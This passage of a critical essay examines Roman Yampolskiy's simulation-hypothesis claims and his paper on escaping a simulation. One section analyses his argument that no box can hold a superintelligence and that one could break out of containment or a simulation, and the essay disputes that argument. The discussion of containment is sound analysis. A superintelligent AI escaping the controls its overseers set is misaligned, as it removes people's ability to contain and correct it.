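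The strength of this evidence depends on how much the promise raises the probability that someone will make the copies. A podcast remark about a technology that doesn't exist should not raise that probability much. Under the self-sampling assumption, Bartlett's credence that he is a copy should rise by almost exactly the same amount. Under the self-indication assumption, the promise adds almost nothing. Before Yampolskiy promised anything, even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would eventually make a billion copies of the interview was enough to justify 99.9% confidence that Bartlett was a copy.

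Such a commitment also applies to the person who makes it. Turchin and colleagues describe a case from the philosopher Preston Greene, in which a woman starts a simulation of her own past and resolves to shut it down if the people inside start one of their own. If retroactive placement works, she is probably inside such a simulation herself, run by someone who made the same resolution and will shut it down because she started one. In the same way, if Yampolskiy's promise gives Bartlett reason to think he is simulated, it gives Yampolskiy the same reason.

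Turchin mentions updateless decision theory, which may give a different result. Roughly, someone who follows it stops asking which copy they are and chooses the policy with the best consequences overall. Yampolskiy would then have to ask whether it would be good to create a billion more Bartletts.

### Would Yampolskiy keep the promise?

The promise is doubtful for several reasons. By the time the price falls to $10 a month, Yampolskiy will remember years of life after the interview. Running the copies then won't change his situation or Bartlett's. He could pay for them out of honesty or curiosity, or set up a system now to run them automatically, but the argument gives him no further reason to spend the money.

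Yampolskiy also has a moral reason not to keep the promise. He writes in his paper that if our world is an experiment on conscious beings, it is unethical, and its subjects should be able to withdraw. The same objection would apply to creating a billion conscious copies of Bartlett without their consent and switching them off after ninety minutes. And if AI is as likely to wipe out humankind within a century as Yampolskiy thinks, he may never be able to run the simulations.

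None of this brings q down to zero, since other people or an AI could simulate a well-known interview without having promised to. But then q depends on their plans, and Bartlett is left with the general argument about who will run simulations and why.

### What the copies would have to be like

A video shows what Bartlett said, but it doesn't record his childhood memories or what he was thinking while Yampolskiy talked. Nobody scanned his brain that day, so a future programmer could not reproduce it exactly. Turchin faces the same problem with people who died long ago, and he proposes creating every possible mind so that the right one must be among them. He expects this to take benevolent AIs of galactic scale working in many universes, far more than $10 a month could buy.

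A rough copy might be enough, however, as long as it produced a coherent person who believed he was Bartlett. A programmer could invent plausible memories, and a simulated Bartlett could not check them against the real ones. In Thomas's argument, details such as what you had for breakfast are likewise almost irrelevant to whether you are simulated.

A more serious difficulty is that the simulations easiest to run in large numbers may not contain anyone conscious. Turchin and colleagues count photographs and YouTube videos as partial simulations. By that standard, every playback of the episode already simulates the interview, but it gives Bartlett no reason to doubt that he was there. They also consider the possibility that conscious experience takes extra computing power and serves no practical purpose. The simulations that need the least computing power, which would also be the most numerous,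 would then contain people who feel nothing, and Bartlett could not be one of them. They reply that consciousness may be a side effect of computation in general, in which case even a copy that needs little computing power would have it.

Even conscious copies might not all count equally. A billion runs of the same conversation would be nearly identical, so it would be efficient to store one and record only how the others differ. PaulAlmond thinks that identical minds running separately would each count, but that compressing them like this would reduce the weight of each. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a mind's weight might depend on the energy its computations use. In their example, each simulation uses a millionth of the energy of a human brain, so a billion of them outweigh one brain by only a thousand to one. Bartlett would still be 99.9% likely to be a copy if he knew that the copies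 would be made. But there is no established theory of how to weigh minds, and Yampolskiy's "one in a billion" assumes that each copy counts exactly as much as the original.

### People who only watched the interview

Yampolskiy promised to simulate the interview, which had two people in it. A program could do this without simulating anyone who later watched it. A viewer at home has experiences that none of the promised copies would have, so even if Yampolskiy kept his promise, the viewer's chance of being one of those copies would be zero.

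The version in his paper avoids this problem, because a simulation of the whole year would include the audience. But it would be a far larger undertaking, since a year in the lives of eight billion people contains more than 20 trillion times as much human experience as the interview, which contains about three hours, counting both men. Viewers who conclude from the promise that they are simulated are therefore assuming that someone will simulate whole years of history, which Yampolskiy did not promise Bartlett.

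## The paper on escaping from a simulation

When Fridman asked how likely it is that we live in a simulation, Yampolskiy said close to 100% and turned to his paper on escaping from one. In the paper, he asks whether people could get out if they were in a simulation. He writes in the abstract that "we do not evaluate evidence for or against such claim", so the paper is not proof of what he told Bartlett, though a listener to the Fridman interview could easily have taken it as evidence.

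Yampolskiy posted the first draft, "How to Hack the Simulation", on 26 October 2022. By 12 January 2023 he had renamed it *Hacking the Simulation: From the Red Pill to the Red Team*. The new title refers to the pill that wakes the hero of *The Matrix* and to the security experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. He repeats the disclaimer in the first paragraph of *Can we hack our way out of the universe?*, his version for the Institute of Art and Ideas, but the introduction printed above the article cites Elon Musk's near-certainty that we are in a simulation.

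The journal version, "How to Escape From the Simulation", came out in 2023 in Seeds of Science. The journal publishes speculative work. Volunteers called gardeners vote on each submission, and the journal prints their best comments after the article. According to Seeds of Science's *Activities* (2024), the gardeners accepted the paper by 18 votes to 1. The editors had told them that being speculative was probably not enough reason to reject an article, and had encouraged them to ask whether they could imagine it contributing to science in some future, "however distant". The vote is therefore good evidence that they found the paper interesting, but not that its conclusion is true.

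Seeds of Science's call for reviewers, *How to Escape from the Simulation*, includes an earlier version of the abstract, which describes the paper's conclusion about containing AI as "an important theoretical result for AI safety research". The published abstract omits this phrase, and the argument is better without it.

### An AI in a box and people in a simulation

AI boxing means keeping an AI in a closed computing environment so that it cannot affect the outside world. Yampolskiy thinks that a boxed AI and a simulated person are in the same position, because each is a mind running on hardware that someone outside controls. His argument goes like this:

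1. No box can hold a superintelligence for ever.
2. If we are in a simulation, the simulation is a box too, and any superintelligence we build is inside it.
3. So a superintelligence could eventually get out of the simulation, and it could help us out as well.
4. Conversely, if nobody can get out even with a superintelligence's help, at least one box is secure, and boxing an AI is possible.

He concludes that either we can escape or we can box an AI: "One or the other must be true." In the section heading, he joins the two with XOR ("exclusive or"), which means that exactly one of them is true.

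The exclusive version is wrong, because some boxes might be secure even if ours is not. Yampolskiy concedes that some simulations may be escapable even if no method works on all of them. He expects a simulation made for entertainment to have weak security and one made to confine dangerous minds to have strong security. If ours were made for entertainment, we might escape, and a careful engineer might still build a secure box.

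That leaves the claim that at least one of the two is possible. It follows if "boxing is possible" means only that someone could build a box that holds a superintelligence. But AI safety researchers need to know whether people can box a mind much cleverer than their own. Yampolskiy allows that a higher intelligence may be able to box a lower one but not the other way round. In that case, simulators cleverer than both us and our AI can keep all of us in, while we can't keep our AI in. We can then neither escape nor box an AI, so it is false that we can do one or the other.

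The writer Calum Chace, who finds the case for the simulation hypothesis "pretty convincing", makes the same objection. He says the two situations are probably "not a true parallel", since a boxed superintelligence is much smarter than we are, while we are presumably much less smart than our simulators. In *Bursting out of Confinement*, the futurist David Wood (2023) asks whether we have to remain less smart than the simulators. If people built a superintelligence, it might match them. Yampolskiy hopes for this too, especially if the simulators only planned for opponents as smart as humans. He reprints a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the simulators are dim and slow, and humankind has half a billion years to think for every three of their days.

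This reply is fair, but it depends on what the simulators are like. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy considers it likely that they are AIs themselves. Our superintelligence would then have to contend with older ones while running on whatever share of their computers they let it use. He also admits that they may have anticipated it and designed the simulation accordingly.

A reader who replied to Seeds of Science on the forum LessWrong disputes the first step. People want something from an AI, so they are likely to use boxes that let information through in both directions. The reader says that nobody has considered a container with no input or feedback from the real world, and that our universe, if it is a simulation, looks like one. This weakens the parallel further, because even a sound proof that useful boxes always fail would not apply to a simulation whose owners never communicate with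 anyone inside.

We can also learn less about boxing from the argument than Yampolskiy hopes. If we are in base reality, there is no simulation to escape from, so the fact that we haven't escaped tells us nothing about boxes. Only someone who already accepts the simulation hypothesis can take comfort from it. Even that person would have to show that escape is impossible, and we can observe only that it hasn't happened yet.

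Yampolskiy offers escape as a possible "plan B" if people can't control superintelligent machines, but the plan relies on one of those machines deciding to take people with it, which it might not do. The plan is even odder given his call for a permanent ban on building superintelligence, because a ban that worked would also remove our best chance of escaping.

Chace reports that Yampolskiy is optimistic about the long run because the simulators have to stop every attempt, while we have to succeed only once. Chace answers that the simulators might rewind the universe to before a successful attempt, which would remove our advantage if they were watching.

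### How far anyone has got

Yampolskiy describes escape as a series of stages. At first, the inhabitants of a simulation don't know they are in one. Then they suspect it, and may find evidence they can test. After that they find a glitch they can reproduce and exploit, and use it to learn about the world outside, perhaps by reading the program that runs them. Next they send information out and talk to the simulators. Finally they move their minds into some sort of body in base reality, and might gain control of the simulators. People who accept the simulation hypothesis have reached the stage of suspicion, which Yampolskiy counts as a trivial form of escape.

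Getting out would prove that we had been in a simulation, but not that we had reached base reality. Yampolskiy points out that the next world might be another simulation, and that it may be impossible to tell the difference. He also suggests agreeing in advance on a sign that would convince the people left behind, such as winning a different lottery jackpot each week for several weeks. Chace relays a simpler test. If Yampolskiy disappears one day, we should conclude that he got out, but if he comes back, it was a temporary Facebook ban.

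Yampolskiy's main example is the 1990 Nintendo game *Super Mario World*. In 2016 a player known as SethBling used precise movements and jumps to write a second game, resembling *Flappy Bird*, into the memory of an ordinary console while *Super Mario World* was running. This took him less than an hour. In 2017 he and Cooper Harasyn used standard controller inputs to install an editor that let them view and change the console's memory on screen. Yampolskiy infers that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could find and carry out such a hack from inside the game.

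This shows that actions within a program can sometimes rewrite it, but not that Mario could have worked out how. In 2016 SethBling plugged in extra controllers and held down some of their buttons, which nobody inside the game could do, and he relied on a flaw that another player had already found. Yampolskiy adds that many such sequences fail if Mario is one pixel out of place, and that researchers who studied an Atari console with ordinary scientific methods learned very little about how it worked. Mario also never left the console. He would have gained power over his own world, but he would still have been several stages from moving around in SethBling's.

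Yampolskiy prints the instructions for the game beside an ancient spell that calls for the blood of a lion cub, because the two read alike. He suggests that even if such spells corresponded to working hacks of our universe, we might lack the details needed to perform them. But the same excuse could be made for any spell that has failed.

The paper ends with a list of things that have not worked, including praying aloud, suddenly travelling somewhere new, mining bitcoin to overload the computer, running the Large Hadron Collider at its current energies, and announcing that you no longer consent to being in a simulation. Torture doesn't make the simulators step in either. Yampolskiy explains the failures by quoting the suggestion that whatever made our universe is probably unlike anything we can comprehend. These efforts would also fail in a world that isn't simulated, so their failure counts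 slightly against the simulation hypothesis. Someone who was 99% sure of the hypothesis, and who expected a 5% chance of a reaction if it was true, should now be about 98.95% sure.

### Signs of computation in physics

Yampolskiy offers some evidence for the simulation hypothesis, although he promises in the abstract not to weigh any. He writes that the hypothesis is arguably the best-fitting interpretation of the results of quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things. Entanglement and superposition "feel like glitches" to him. In entanglement, measurements on distant particles match in ways that everyday physics can't explain, and in superposition, a particle has no single definite state until someone measures it. He recommends looking for exploitable effects at this scale and regards every new quantum experiment as an attempt to hack the simulation.

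According to Chace, this reminds Yampolskiy of video games, which save computing power by drawing only what the player is looking at. But "measurement" in quantum mechanics doesn't require a person to look. A detector in an empty room can do it, and so can stray air molecules. A programmer short of computing power would also do better to leave quantum mechanics out, because it is so hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. A full description of 300 entangled particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

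Some journalists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same physics. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and Bostrom recalls that some media reported this as proof that we are not in a simulation. He replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the results. If quantum mechanics would be unsurprising whether or not we were in a simulation, it is weak evidence either way.

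In 2026 Yampolskiy also read the speed of light and the Big Bang as signs of computation, comparing them to a computer's maximum speed and the moment a program starts. But a slow computer would not make light look slow to anyone inside the simulation, because their thoughts would slow down by the same amount. A speed limit could reduce the computation the simulators need, since each region would depend only on its surroundings from one step to the next. However, it would be evidence of a simulation only if it were more likely in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones, and nobody has a sample of either.

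A further difficulty arises if the simulators are "future us running ancestral simulations", the guess Yampolskiy preferred when he spoke to Rogan. People recreating their own past would presumably copy their own physics. Base reality would then also have entanglement, a speed of light and a Big Bang, and a computer would not be the cause of any of them.

According to Chace, Yampolskiy has two other reasons. The first is that evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection, stop working well after a week or two. This suggests to him that complex agents like us needed an engineer. But life on Earth has had about four billion years, and the engineers would need an origin too. The second is that the hard problem of consciousness, why brain activity comes with experience at all, gets easier if we are players in the simulation. But a player's mind is outside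 the game, so this only moves the problem to another world. It also supports a hypothesis in which we are players, whereas in the one he defended to Bartlett, AI supplies the inhabitants.

Wood says the paper persuaded him to take the subject more seriously, but he doesn't accept these signs. He writes that "the simulator of the gaps" is no more compelling than the god of the gaps, the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. He prefers Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles follow the same laws whether or not they are measured, so there is no oddity for a simulator to explain.

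Bostrom is just as sceptical about people who say they have seen glitches. We should expect some such reports even in base reality, because people hallucinate, misremember and commit fraud, and he thinks these are still the most likely causes even if we are in a simulation. Simulators could also cover up any mistakes, as he argued against Vazza, and our own brains do something similar every night, when we fail to notice that we are dreaming. This reply is especially damaging to the quantum argument, because a glitch would break the rules, while entanglement and superposition are part of them and physicists can reproduce both whenever they like.

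The physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed a test in 2014. They suggested that if a simulation divided space into a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might not arrive equally from all directions. Bostrom thinks superintelligent simulators would be unlikely to use such a crude method, since physicists already have techniques that remove this kind of error from their own simulations. So if the rays did arrive equally from all directions, believers would have little reason to change their minds.

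In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to people who ask for his opinion by asking whether we could hope to learn more about the simulation by examining the world. If not, he will add it to his list of worries at number 4,385. If so, he wants to hear the evidence. He would change his mind if Windows' blue error screen appeared across the sky. He suspects that a computer could in principle simulate the final laws of physics, but he doesn't think this would settle the matter. Even if our physics were uncomputable, a larger universe with uncomputable physics could still be simulating us.

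Chalmers, who was on a panel with him, replied that the question is meaningful even if we can never answer it. If we ran a simulation ourselves, it would be true that its inhabitants were in one, whether or not they could tell. Aaronson would only call such a question "pre-meaningful", though an actual escape would satisfy him completely. Chalmers is more convincing here, but showing that the question is meaningful doesn't justify Yampolskiy's near-certainty. That would require evidence or a strong argument, and physics has so far provided only analogies.

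### Could an attempt get us shut down?

Preston Greene warned in 2020 that looking for evidence that we live in a simulation might be dangerous. As Bostrom summarises the argument, the simulators may be running our world to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If we found proof that we were in a simulation, our history would stop resembling theirs, so the simulation would lose its value and the simulators might turn it off.

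Merely discussing the idea shouldn't have this effect. Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that every civilisation, including the real one, probably goes through a stage of wondering whether it is simulated. Simulators would have no more reason to panic at this than at their subjects developing science or religion. Bostrom agrees, and says that philosophical arguments are safe because simulated and unsimulated people would both make them and reach the same conclusions. By the same reasoning, most of the quantum experiments that Yampolskiy counts as attempted hacks should be safe, since physicists in base reality would run them too, unless they produce a result that those physicists could never get.

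Whether Greene's warning holds depends on what the simulators want. If they were studying how people react to discovering the simulation, they would want us to discover it. Yampolskiy raises the possibility that our world is an escape game, built to be solved. But we don't know their purpose, and if we guess wrong, everyone could die.

Yampolskiy says that any specific exploit should count as hazardous information, and that he and Bostrom have both taken "some risk with the whole of humanity" by publishing. He is reassured that we are still here after many papers on the simulation hypothesis. But our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because nobody would be left to notice if one of those papers had ended the world. He also mentions that the simulators might have shut us down and restarted us with better security.

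Greene and Bostrom conclude that we should be very reluctant to run a test that might work. Bostrom says that trying to hack the simulation "does not seem well-advised", and compares it to banging two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

Yampolskiy's best answer is that the simulators might shut us down anyway. He lists avoiding an "unprovoked simulation shutdown" among the reasons to escape, and the paper he wrote with Turchin predicts that simulations end once they have served their purpose. If so, doing nothing is also dangerous. But this would justify trying to escape only if the attempt were more likely to save us than to get us shut down, and Yampolskiy doesn't estimate either probability.
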